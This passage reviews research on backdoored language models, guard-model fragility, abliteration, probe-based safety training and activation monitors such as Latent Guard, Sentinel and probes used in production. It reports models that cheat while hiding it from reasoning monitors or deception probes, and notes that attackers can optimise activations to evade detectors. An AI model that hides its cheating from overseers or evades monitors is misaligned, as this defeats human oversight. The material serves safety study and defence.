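Haselhorst and colleagues tested eight backdoored models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained four themselves and took four from other developers. The hidden behaviours ranged from writing a hostile phrase to fulfilling harmful requests. The researchers measured each model's disagreement on a group of prompts in standard deviations above its average on harmless ones. Prompts that contained the trigger scored between 7 and 205. An investigator would not have those prompts, so it matters more whether related prompts stand out. In one model, users triggered the backdoor by expressing an obsession with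 Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of general prompts, the group that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1, and a group about obsession with other fictional worlds scored 2.7. Neither group activates the backdoor, but together they suggest what triggers it. The second score is weaker evidence, since one or two of 518 groups would score that high by chance. The researchers had also added a few groups close to the triggers by hand, which made the search easier than it might be in practice.

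Haselhorst and colleagues trained this model on 90% ordinary data, a higher share than Minder and colleagues needed to remove most of their traces, yet the trigger still stood out clearly. A trigger can therefore leave a strong signal even when narrow data is mixed with ordinary data, although these researchers, too, planted the backdoor on purpose.

Two of the models fulfil harmful requests when the prompt contains an arbitrary string of characters. No ordinary prompt resembles such a string, so the method could not lead an investigator to it. But *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them*, a companion post, reports that requests about cyberattacks, explosives and similar subjects scored about 4 to 6 even without the trigger. The backdoor training may have changed how these models process harmful requests in general. However, the clean model in this test was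 a separately trained chat version of Llama 2, and two chat models trained separately may differ most on the requests both have learned to refuse. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal way to tell these explanations apart.

The two detection methods can also work together. When the Harry Potter model wrote 512 user messages, following the method of Bullwinkel and colleagues, only one mentioned Harry Potter, and it would not have activated the backdoor. That message still ranked second when the messages were scored by disagreement with the clean imitation.

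The imitation method needs a suitable clean model. When Haselhorst and colleagues used one from a different family, the scores for trigger prompts fell from about 7–10 to 3–4, and related prompts became harder to distinguish from noise. Trying to hide the Harry Potter backdoor from the method also made it less reliable as a backdoor, but they tried this on no other backdoor. They have not tested larger models. The method compares activations at the end of the prompt, so it could miss a backdoor that activates only well into the answer.

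## When recognition itself fails: safety classifiers after fine-tuning

A guard model is a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Developers run one alongside a chat model to block harmful requests or answers. *ConsisGuard* (2026) lists Llama Guard and WildGuard among the models that classify text directly in this way. A chat model can stop refusing harmful requests and still recognise them as harmful, because recognition and refusal are separate steps. A guard model's label directly reports what it recognises, so training that disturbs the label might also damage recognition.

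### Guard models after harmless fine-tuning

Companies may fine-tune a guard model on text from their own field, such as medicine or law. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) tested whether such fine-tuning is safe when the data is harmless. They used three guard models from 2024: IBM's Granite Guardian 3.0 with 2 billion parameters, Meta's Llama Guard 3 with 8 billion, and WildGuard with 7 billion. They briefly fine-tuned each on Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions and answers. Alpaca is an imperfect substitute for field-specific data, because it teaches a model to answer questions and contains no safety labels.

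Hossain and colleagues recorded the last layer's activations at the final token of 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts, some of them repeats. They measured how far apart the two groups were with

separation = |m_harmful − m_harmless| / (s_harmful + s_harmless)

where m is a group's average activation and s is its spread around that average. They also used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how the whole set of prompts is arranged before and after training. A CKA of 1 means the same arrangement and 0 means an unrelated one. For behaviour, they searched the replies to 20 harmful prompts for words that signal a refusal. Each cell of the table gives the value before fine-tuning, after it, and after fine-tuning with a defence that they designed.

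| Guard model | Distance between averages | Separation | CKA with the original | Replies counted as refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 12.19 → 0.00 → 11.36 | 0.68 → 0.00 → 0.55 | 1.00 → 0.00 → 0.98 | 85% → 0% → 75% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 12.34 → 9.97 → 11.25 | 0.62 → 0.47 → 0.54 | 1.00 → 0.83 → 0.83 | 5% → 15% → 25% |
| WildGuard | 11.03 → 7.94 → 8.64 | 0.97 → 1.01 → 1.08 | 1.00 → 0.83 → 0.86 | 35% → 5% → 20% |

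Hossain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning completely destroyed Granite Guardian's boundary between harmful and harmless prompts. But a CKA of zero means that the arrangement of all the prompts was lost, not only the difference between the two groups, and they describe the model's replies as off-topic and incoherent. The figures would look the same if the last layer had started to produce nearly identical activations for every prompt, perhaps because of a numerical fault in the training run. The study did not test the model's other abilities, so it cannot rule out a general breakdown.

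Hossain and colleagues did not refit a probe, so their result does not show whether the harm signal was erased or moved. They did recompute the averages after training, which rules out a simple rotation within the last layer, because a rotation would leave the distance between them unchanged. The signal could still have survived in an earlier layer or along a direction in which activations vary very little. Under the INSEP defence, a refit probe could still separate the two groups along such a direction. Refit probes could also still read the harm signal in the code models studied in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*.

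The study also doesn't show how much worse the guard models became at detecting harm. A guard model answers with a label, not a refusal. *DARWIN* (2026), which compares several guard models, takes "unsafe" as Llama Guard 3's verdict and "yes" as a newer Granite Guardian's. A search for refusal words would count a correct "unsafe" as ambiguous. This probably explains why the unmodified Llama Guard "refused" only one of 20 harmful prompts, while 90% of its replies counted as ambiguous. By the same measure, Llama Guard was slightly safer after fine-tuning.

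WildGuard's results look more like disconnection. Its refusals fell from seven to one, but the separation rose slightly because the spread within each group shrank by about as much as the distance between the groups. Hossain and colleagues also conclude that the training disrupted WildGuard's decision and left its representation in place. This result weakens their broader claim that separation predicts a guard model's behaviour, since separation and refusals fell together only in Granite Guardian.

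They propose that Granite Guardian collapsed because guard models concentrate safety in a few directions, which makes them efficient but fragile. As evidence, they report that 77% of the change in Granite Guardian's activations lay within a "safety subspace" of 32 directions. A large share is unsurprising, because those directions include the ones along which the prompts vary most for any reason. WildGuard's separation held even though its share was 65%.

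They also contrast Granite Guardian's fall of 85 points with a fall of about 55 that earlier work found in general-purpose models. More recently, *SafeAnchor* (2026) reported that Llama-2-7B-Chat lost 47.8 points on a safety score when it was adapted to several fields in turn. Because the tests and training differ, these comparisons do not establish that guard models are more fragile.

The defence adds a penalty during fine-tuning:

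L = L_task + λ · Σ |F ⊙ U(h_new − h_old)|²

Here h_new − h_old is the change in a prompt's activation, U keeps the part within the safety subspace, and F gives more weight to directions in which activations are large. The sum runs over several layers, and λ rises when the penalty and the new task pull the weights in opposite directions. With this penalty, Granite Guardian kept most of its refusals and its separation.

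The extent of the recovery is uncertain. The table shows the distance between Granite Guardian's averages returning to 93% of its original value, but a plot of the same layer shows it falling from 20.39 to 0.04 and recovering only to 2.80, or 14% of the original. The penalty also uses the same 80 prompts as the measurements, so the separation may not hold for new prompts. The defence looks more effective on four public benchmarks, where WildGuard's attack success rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after ordinary fine-tuning but was only 3.6% with the defence. However, that rate measures how often WildGuard gives harmful answers, not how accurately it labels requests.

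### A malware classifier that reverses its evidence

*Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (Fetterman, 2026) traced a classifier's errors to particular parts of the network. The classifier was Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a security model made by training the base version of Llama-3.1-8B further on security texts and then on instructions. Fetterman used it to classify scripts in PowerShell, Microsoft's command language, as malicious or benign, and compared it with Meta's own chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. Both models started from the same base model, so a difference between them could come from the later training of either one.

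The main test used 293 pairs of scripts, one malicious and one benign, that shared suspicious commands, so the commands alone could not distinguish them. In both models, an attention head in the first layer responds to suspicious commands, and a few heads in layer 12 add evidence of malice to the residual stream. When Fetterman used activation patching on four of the layer-12 heads in Foundation-Sec, the average margin in favour of "malicious" fell from 4.71 to 0.89, and the verdict changed in 87 pairs. Disabling the same heads removed only about 40% of the margin, so other parts of the model probably carry some of the evidence.

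Llama does this computation in the same layers but across more attention heads. Fetterman concludes that Foundation-Sec inherited the computation from Llama and that its security training concentrated it in fewer heads.

On a smaller set of 74 pairs, Foundation-Sec was 100% accurate and Llama 95.3%. The gain came from fewer false alarms. But when Fetterman rewrote malicious scripts without changing what they did, Foundation-Sec missed 19 of 153 and Llama missed none.

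In the missed scripts that Fetterman examined, the layer-12 heads still responded to the evidence of malice much as before, but MLPs across layers 0 to 12 added an opposing signal that turned the verdict towards "benign" before layer 13. On the same scripts, Llama's signal at that point still favoured "malicious". This is a kind of disconnection, although the model's stated judgment was wrong. The explanation is based on groups of only about four scripts each, and Fetterman has not identified which MLPs matter most.

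Fetterman also fitted linear probes to Llama's residual stream just before layer 13. On held-out scripts, the probes predicted how much each of the four heads contributed to the evidence of malice, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.87. These high correlations are unsurprising because the heads have just added their output to the residual stream. The correlation was only 0.41 when the same Llama activations were used to predict how strongly Foundation-Sec's verdicts depended on the heads. Squaring the correlations shows that the activations explained 64% to 76% of the variation within Llama and 17% across the two models.

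The quantity being predicted changed along with the model, so the drop does not measure how much accuracy a frozen probe lost. Fetterman reports no AUC for a probe that separates malicious from benign scripts in Foundation-Sec. At 0.41, the prediction is too noisy for individual scripts, so Fetterman recommends averaging over groups of scripts that use the same command and testing the groups that have changed most.

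Another check compares how the two models respond when a suspicious command is masked. For one command, masking made Llama less confident that scripts were malicious and Foundation-Sec more confident. The difference identified a weak point in Foundation-Sec before Fetterman had tested any rewritten scripts, but the check did not identify the other commands on which Foundation-Sec failed.

Ordinary accuracy tests can also fail to reveal such weaknesses in guard models. *PromptSleuth* (2025) reports that a small guard model made no errors on its original dataset after fine-tuning but missed 85 of 100 malicious prompts with altered content.

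### Why classifiers might differ from chat models

Training a classifier may put more direct pressure on harm recognition than training a chat model to comply. Suppose a classifier computes the probability p that a prompt is unsafe from its activation h:

p = σ(w · h + b)

where σ converts any number into a probability. If the training label y is 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, the standard loss has the gradient

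∂L/∂h = (p − y) w

Training a safety classifier to call harmful prompts safe sets their label y to 0, which pushes their activations along −w, directly towards those of safe prompts. Training a chat model to comply with harmful requests makes the words of a harmful answer more likely, but the model must still represent the request to answer it. This training may need to change little more than the opening words of the answer, where Qi and colleagues found the largest changes in Llama 2.

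This explanation is a hypothesis, because a classifier can also learn the wrong labels by changing w or b, which would leave the difference between the activations intact. It also doesn't explain Granite Guardian's collapse, because the Alpaca data contained no labels that could push harmful and harmless prompts together.

Experiments on models without such training support one part of the hypothesis, that labelling a request relies more directly on harm recognition than answering it does. In *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025), reasoning models declined a classification task when steered against compliance, but answered that the prompt was safe when steered against perceived harmfulness. *Why Not Act on What You Know?* (2025) found that chat models paid more attention to the harmful parts of a prompt when judging it than when answering it.

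Training a language model on labels can also damage its ability to generate text. In *CLSGen*, Yoon, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model only to classify medical texts. Its generated text began to disagree with its classifications at the start of training, and after 11 passes through the data the model could hardly write anything meaningful.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct comparison in *ToxScreen*. They used the same collection of harmful requests to plant two kinds of backdoor in six models. One kind made a model fulfil harmful requests, and the other made it label them safe. The table shows how often the strongest backdoor of each kind worked when the trigger was present.

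| Model | Fulfils harmful requests | Labels harmful requests safe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | 22% | 100% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 64% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82% | 15% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 79% | 70% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 40% | 96% |

False labels were easier to produce than harmful compliance in four of the six models, but much harder in Llama-3.1-8B. The two scores are not equivalent, because a false label takes one word, while a harmful answer has to satisfy a separate judge. In the Qwen3-4B classifier, 97% of randomly chosen tokens also flipped the label, so its score of 100% is little evidence of an effect specific to the trigger. Hughes and colleagues did not test whether harm could still be detected inside the models, so their results do not show which kind of training damages recognition more.

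A classifier's errors can make it seem to have forgotten more than it has. *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* (2024) studied image classifiers fine-tuned on only some of their original categories. After fine-tuning, the classifiers were worse at identifying the categories left out, but a simple classifier built from their internal features was better at identifying them than before.

The length of training may matter as much as the kind. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial grammar, then continued training them on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped producing text that used the other half, but they could still interpret those rules in context until they had trained for orders of magnitude longer.

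Luo and colleagues explain the delay by how weights move. Let η be the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and t the number of steps. Then

movement under a steady push ∝ η t

movement under random noise ∝ η √t

The time needed to move a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η under a steady push and 1/η² under noise, where η is the learning rate. In the experiments, the loss of behaviour followed the first rule and the loss of representations the second, so tripling the learning rate would make the behaviour disappear in a third of the time and the representations deteriorate in a ninth of the time.

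A small model trained on English and French showed a similar delay. During further training on English alone, it stopped writing French well before it reached step 100, but its representations of French deteriorated only after that step. If French was added back to the training data before then, the model recovered its French at once. In two small Qwen2.5-Coder models, the delay appeared only in some cases.

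If harmful fine-tuning works the same way, harm recognition could survive a short attack and still be destroyed by a much longer one. Granite Guardian collapsed completely after a short run, which doesn't fit slow drift and is another reason to suspect a general breakdown.

Varying the learning rate, η, could also test the hypothesis about classifiers. Researchers could train copies of one model on the same harmful prompts at several learning rates, teaching some copies to mislabel the prompts and others to comply with them, and refit probes throughout training. If false labels directly degrade recognition, the time until the probes fail should scale with 1/η in the mislabelling copies. If only noise erodes recognition in the compliant copies, that time should scale with 1/η² for them.

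## Restoring safe behaviour from the harm signal of an abliterated model

Abliteration stops a model from refusing, but probes on its activations can often still distinguish harmful from harmless text. Lena Libon and colleagues at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen tested whether this remaining signal is good enough to make the model safe again. Their full study, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, appeared in September 2026, after an ICML 2026 workshop paper, *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*.

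The researchers started with an abliterated copy of Llama-3-8B (2024) and with Mistral-7B-Instruct (2023), which its developers never trained to refuse. Both models comply with most harmful requests. The safety signal for training came entirely from probes on the models' own activations, without example refusals or ratings of the models' answers.

### A penalty on the harm score

These probes read the model's answer, whereas most of the probes described so far read the request. Libon and colleagues fitted them in a layer just past the middle of the network, using 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers, and gave every token its answer's label. Each probe gives every token a score z, and a positive score means harmful.

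The training then repeats a cycle. The model writes answers to harmful and harmless prompts, the probe scores every token, and the weights change to reduce

L = average over answer tokens of max(0, 1 + z) + β · KL

The first term penalises any token that scores above −1, which sets a margin of one unit past the boundary at 0. A token that scores 0.5 adds 1.5 to the penalty, and one that scores −0.4 adds 0.6. Tokens at −1 or below add nothing, so lowering their scores further does not reduce the penalty.

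KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from those of the starting model on a fixed set of ordinary questions and answers. The constant β weights this term. Without the KL term, the model could reduce the penalty by answering everything with nonsense.

Libon and colleagues also tried a stricter detector, which they call a polytope. It combines 16 probes on non-linear features of the activations and counts a token as harmful if any probe gives it a score above zero.

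The study compared three ways of handling the probes during training. Frozen probes never change. Continuously updated probes train a little further after every change to the model, while retrained probes start from scratch after every change. Updating and retraining both use the original labelled answers, but with activations from the current model.

### Frozen probes and moving ones

When the probes were frozen, the penalty fell to zero, but the StrongREJECT score on 100 harmful requests stayed above 0.40. The activations had moved across the probes' fixed boundary without the answers becoming harmless.

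Continuously updated and retrained probes turned by up to about 90 degrees as they followed the harm direction as it moved, and the model's answers became much less harmful. The table gives StrongREJECT scores on 40 other harmful requests, asked either plainly or with the start of a compliant answer supplied. For each training run, Libon and colleagues chose the least harmful version of the model that kept at least 95% of its general ability.

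| Training | Llama, plain request | Llama, answer started | Mistral, plain request | Mistral, answer started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Frozen linear probe | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Frozen polytope | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Continuously updated linear probe | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Continuously updated polytope | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Retrained linear probe | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
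| Retrained polytope | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Updating the probes probably works because each update refits them to the same labelled answers. If the model changes how it represents those answers, the next update adjusts the probes to match, and the penalty returns. Writing less harmful text reduces the penalty for longer.

The original Llama 3, with its refusals intact, scored 0.09 on plain requests but 0.59 when given the start of a compliant answer. The models trained against moving probes did far better on the second test, probably because the penalty covers every token of the answer, while ordinary safety training mostly changes the first few.

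An automated search for text that makes a model comply also had little success against the continuously updated models, which scored between 0.01 and 0.13. For Llama this is weak evidence, because the same search lowered even the untreated abliterated model's score, from 0.76 to 0.34. Libon and colleagues point out that they did not adapt any of these attacks to their method. Attackers have got around activation-based defences before by targeting them specifically, so the low scores do not establish that the models are secure.

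### What the models write instead of refusing

The models trained against continuously updated probes explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model explained that a "bomb" in cooking is an especially tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers looked like compliance but contained nothing usable. A large share, particularly from Mistral, was disrupted text, such as a single sentence repeated many times. One request for fake customer reviews produced an empty numbered list.

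Broken text scores as well on StrongREJECT as a clear refusal, so part of the improvement comes from the model becoming less coherent on harmful requests. Libon and colleagues attribute the odd answers to the objective, which penalises certain activations but does not specify what a good answer looks like. They suggest combining the method with ordinary safety training, which does specify this.

The models seem to handle harmless requests almost as well as before. They fully or partly refused at most 6% of the safe XSTest prompts, compared with 1% and 2% for the two starting models. But that test counts refusals, so it might not reveal cases where a model misread a harmless question.

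### A second abliteration, and further fine-tuning

Libon and colleagues then abliterated the trained models. Abliterating the original Llama 3 raised its StrongREJECT score from 0.09 to 0.76. The scores of the four models trained against continuously updated probes changed by between −0.03 and +0.07. Changes this small may be noise, since one of these models scored 0.22 in one evaluation and 0.35 in another on the same 40 requests. Models trained against retrained probes resisted abliteration less consistently, and the scores of three of the four rose by 0.18 to 0.22.

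These models may resist abliteration because it targets refusal, and they avoid harm almost entirely by other means. An attack that targets those other means could do better, but nobody has reported trying one.

Fine-tuning easily undid the safe behaviour. After training on 400 harmless conversations, the Llama model with the continuously updated polytope rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while the original Llama 3 rose only from 0.11 to 0.12. When at least a fifth of the conversations were harmful, every model, including the original, ended between 0.66 and 0.87.

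The repair is less durable than the safety training that abliteration removed. Libon and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that their training makes only a small change to the abliterated model, and that further training overrides this change. This would fit Poppi and Lukas's proposal that fine-tuning tends to reverse a model's most recent and shallowest training.

### What the surviving signal can do

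After the training, Libon and colleagues refitted linear probes on the continuously updated models. Their AUC was 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 for the starting Mistral model and 0.89 for the abliterated Llama. Results were similar on three other text datasets, although one Mistral model's AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.91 on one of them.

The study gives no AUC for Llama 3 before abliteration, so these figures do not show how much of the harm signal the edit removed. However, Mistral, which never learned to refuse, had almost the same AUC as the abliterated Llama 3. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding that most of the signal comes from pre-training.

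Part of the harm signal comes from alarming words. In one of the Llama model's harmless recipes, a newly fitted probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". Tsatsos had found the same weakness in probes applied to requests.

The change in behaviour provides evidence that an AUC cannot. Later layers choose the next word from the activations that the penalty acts on, so making those activations look harmless can change what the model writes. But the results with frozen probes show that the score does not always track behaviour, and almost any strong pressure on the activations could disrupt the text. A run against probes trained on random labels would have shown how much of the effect was specific to harm.

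*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) provides better evidence. Fel, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, repeated Libon and colleagues' method on the same two models. They compared it with a version in which a frozen copy of the starting model processes each answer. The copy's activations are used to score the answer for harm, and the model being trained is rewarded for low scores. Because the score depends on the copy's activations, the model being trained can't lower it by rearranging its own activations and has to change what it writes.

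With this reward, the average StrongREJECT score fell from about 0.70 to 0.01 in both models, compared with 0.16 for Mistral and 0.19 for Llama in the paper's runs of the original method. In the Llama experiment, the copy that scored the answers was also abliterated, so its activations still held enough information about harm to train a model to avoid harmful answers almost completely. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that abliteration erases harm recognition. It fits disconnection well, although the experiment used the signal in written answers and did not test whether the model recognised harmful requests.

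The training also brought back some refusals, although it included no example refusals. Afterwards, Llama refused 14% of safe XSTest prompts and Mistral 20%. Abliteration had made refusals rare in Llama but evidently had not removed its ability to refuse. Much longer training made the models nearly useless on harmful requests, as their answers turned into long moralising passages or strings of refusals. The share of safe prompts they answered also fell, to 40% for Mistral and 58% for Llama. Fel and colleagues ran each setting only once, so small differences between methods may not be reliable.

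### The dispute over training on internal signals

Some safety researchers object to this kind of training however well it works. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, and never on the tools they use to see how it got there, because they need those tools to discover misbehaviour and training against them teaches the model to defeat them. His main example is an OpenAI experiment that penalised signs of cheating in models' written reasoning. This eventually produced a model that still cheated but no longer revealed it in its reasoning.

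People who train with probes were familiar with this concern. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) discusses it as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, defended research on such training in *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training* (2026). All training pushes a model towards an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason to train on outputs but not on activations. Some aims may even be easier to specify through activations, such as acting well for the right reasons and not just because someone is watching. Nanda considers the loss of auditing tools the strongest objection, but doubts that those tools are good enough yet for audits to depend on them.

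Commenters on Nanda's post replied that an audit needs a detector that has played no part in training. A developer who trains on outputs can still look for hidden misbehaviour in the activations, but one who trains on the activations and then finds nothing wrong in them can't tell whether the misbehaviour has stopped or has only become unreadable. One commenter expected companies to adopt a useful method without first checking for this problem. Nanda answered that activations allow many kinds of detector, and that defeating one doesn't necessarily defeat the others.

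For harmfulness, the experiments support this, but they also show that the critics are right that a developer's existing detector can fail after training. Fel and colleagues applied the probe fitted on each starting model, unchanged, after training with Libon and colleagues' method. Its AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.64 in Mistral and to 0.52, close to guessing, in Llama. Probes refit after training still reached 0.84 to 0.86. After 400 updates to Mistral, eight times the usual number, the old probe's AUC was 0.30, so it tended to rank harmless answers as more harmful than harmful ones. A refit probe still reached at least 0.83.

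The damage to the old probe depends on how the harm score enters the training. Let s be the score of an answer and p the probability that the model writes it. When the model being trained computes its own score, the gradient of the average score has two parts:

gradient = average of (s · ∇ log p) + average of ∇s

Training moves the weights against this gradient. The term with log p makes high-scoring answers less likely. The term with ∇s lowers an answer's score without changing its text, so a model can score low on the probe and still give harmful answers. Libon and colleagues' penalty acts through ∇s. A reward acts only through the log p term, and with rewards the original probe kept an AUC of 0.84 to 0.86 in Fel and colleagues' main runs. To test this explanation, Fel and colleagues added a penalty like Libon and colleagues' to a method that had left the original probe mostly intact. The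 probe's AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.67 in Mistral and from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama.

Goodfire has an interest in the outcome. According to *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a 2026 review of the research, the company offers a training platform on which it has reproduced a method that uses probes as rewards. But the finding that rewards leave the old probe working comes with an equally clear finding that penalties make it stop working. Libon and colleagues also found independently that refitting works.

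Nanda's more specific worry was that repeatedly refitting probes during training "will eventually break your ability to probe". Nanda expected a frozen probe to be fairly harmless, since a new one would probably work afterwards. That was correct, but training against frozen probes also did little to make the models safer. Whether refitting breaks probing remains open. In the workshop paper, new probes still worked at every layer, but in the full study, some later layers became harder to read when the probes were retrained from scratch. Fel and colleagues found that frequent refitting in a small artificial network left a concept readable only to a non-linear probe. Their language models showed no clear sign of this, but most of those runs lasted only 50 updates.

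*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* proposes that developers may train on a measure of good behaviour, from either outputs or activations, as long as they keep other measures for checking the model and those don't fail along with the first. According to the review, it is hard to know which measures fail together. Probes in different layers of one model probably fail together to some extent, because Fel and colleagues found that a penalty at layer 19 damaged the original probes from about layer 6 upwards.

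A probe may stop working even if it is kept out of training. The review describes an experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues in which ordinary reinforcement learning taught a model to cheat on programming tasks. Training didn't involve a probe, but the AUC of general deception probes still fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. A new probe trained on that kind of cheating reached an AUC of 1.00.

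Refitting can solve this problem only if someone has labelled examples of the behaviour. Labelled examples of harmful answers are plentiful, but dishonesty is harder, as another experiment by Libon and colleagues shows. They trained Qwen3-14B against dishonesty probes, and the share of honest answers rose from 47% to as much as 75% on a test that pressures models to contradict their own beliefs. Refit probes had an AUC of 0.99 on examples like those used to fit them, but only 0.69 to 0.72 on the honesty test. The figure on that test was 0.73 before training, so an auditor's detector would have been weak even without this training.

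## Using the harm signal as a monitor

Libon and colleagues used the harm signal to change a model. A monitor only reads the signal while people use the model, without changing the model itself. This is easier, but someone has to be able to run the monitor, and its alarms have to be accurate enough to act on.

### Who can run one

A probe needs a model's activations, so only someone who runs the model can use one. A company that hosts customers' fine-tuned models can do this. It holds the weights of every copy and usually those of the original model too. Customers can reach their copies only through the company's servers, so a customer who has trained a copy to comply with harmful requests can't switch the monitor off. The company can also run its own labelled prompts through each new copy and refit the probe before deploying it.

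Someone who downloads open weights can run the model on their own machine without the monitor. Abliteration requires direct access to the weights, so most abliterated models probably run where nobody else can monitor them. If their harm signal survives, it would be useful mainly to a hosting company that lets customers upload their own weights.

### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues propose a monitor called Latent Guard in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. It checks whether the activation at the last token of the user's instruction is closer to the cluster of activations from harmful requests that the model refused or to the cluster from harmless requests that it accepted. If the activation is closer to the harmful cluster, the operator can cut off the response.

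Latent Guard was about as accurate as Llama Guard 3 and sometimes better. The test prompts included three kinds of jailbreak that had worked on the monitored models, as well as plain requests that the models had wrongly accepted or refused. Latent Guard's advantage was especially large on prompts that use persuasion to get a harmful answer. With Qwen2, it classified 75% of these correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard.

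The choice of prompts probably made the test harder for Latent Guard, because every jailbreak had already got past the model whose activations it reads. But all the persuasion prompts were harmful, so 75% is only a detection rate, and a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Latent Guard did particularly well on harmless requests that the models had refused, which is some evidence that it doesn't flag everything, but results on those requests can't establish how often it would raise a false alarm on ordinary traffic.

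Zhao and colleagues call Latent Guard robust to fine-tuning attacks because the harm signal it uses barely changed in their fine-tuned models. But if a modified copy of the model refuses nothing, there are no refused requests from which to compute the harmful cluster. The operator must either keep the cluster centres from the original model, which may no longer fit the copy, or compute new ones from requests people labelled as harmful.

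### Sentinel

*Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (Liu, He et al., USENIX Security 2026) reports that adding misleading context to harmful prompts reduced refusals by 41%, while the performance of probes in the middle layers fell by only 6%. The paper's detector, Sentinel, combines several layers.

Building Sentinel starts with training a small probe at every layer on the activation at the prompt's final token and keeping the layers where the probe works well. Harmful prompts are then reworded in 16 ways, and if two layers' probes respond alike to the rewordings, only one of those layers is kept. The activations from the remaining five to eight layers go into a single classifier with fewer than five million parameters, which takes about 50 milliseconds per prompt. No layer detected every rewording, but different layers tended to miss different ones,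 so Sentinel combines them.

Sentinel's average accuracy on four test sets ranged from 0.905 to 0.937 across six Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters, while Llama Guard 3 averaged 0.583. On a separate collection of jailbreak prompts, Sentinel scored 0.912, compared with 0.718 for the best of three earlier detectors that also use the model's internals.

These comparisons make Sentinel look better than it is. Its harmful training examples were 1,000 prompts derived from sexual images, and its harmless ones were 1,000 sentences about pleasant scenes at home. Three of the four test sets contain prompts written for image generators, whereas Llama Guard is designed for conversations. Neither Sentinel nor Llama Guard raised any false alarms on those three sets, so the harmless prompts must have been easy to classify.

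On the fourth set, which includes tweets and harmful requests from several sources, Sentinel's accuracy was about 0.84 for every model. The reported precision and recall imply that about 84% of the prompts were harmful, so flagging every prompt would have been about as accurate. They also imply that Sentinel flagged more than 90% of the harmless prompts. With the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, Sentinel caught only 5% to 26% of the harmful prompts. Llama Guard missed far more harmful prompts at its normal setting, but it flagged only about 6% of the harmless ones.

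Attackers can optimise activations to evade internal detectors. Those with full knowledge of the detector always succeeded against a single-layer detector and succeeded up to 58% of the time against Sentinel.

Liu and colleagues tested only the developers' released models, not fine-tuned or abliterated copies. Their results support the idea that the harm signal remains readable when a prompt defeats refusal, but they don't show whether Sentinel would work after the weights change.

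### Probes at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Two large developers have moved from experiments to monitoring real users. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the prompt's activations in a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Very long prompts were the hardest to monitor. A simple linear probe scores every token and averages the scores, so a short harmful request inside hundreds of thousands of tokens of harmless code hardly changes the average. Using the highest single score instead catches the request, but then any harmless token can raise a false alarm. One probe that used this method flagged 82% of long, harmless prompts. As a compromise, the researchers computed a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and used the highest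 of these averages.

The table compares this probe with the simple one and with a separate copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify requests.

| Error | Simple averaged probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| False alarms, legitimate security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
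| Missed attacks, short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks, long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks, several messages | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |

The chosen probe performs similarly to the language model in most rows, but is clearly worse when an attack develops over several messages. It costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Kramár and colleagues got the best results by using the probe for clear cases and the language model for uncertain ones. When about 8% of prompts went to the language model, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

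Anthropic's system monitors both prompts and answers to guard against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that reads all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model writes. When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a separate classifier made from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

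Training a probe to raise an alarm partway through an answer is harder than it sounds, because each training label applies to a whole exchange. A harmful exchange may begin innocently, and the probe shouldn't learn to flag the beginning. The researchers first smooth the probe's score z over 16 tokens:

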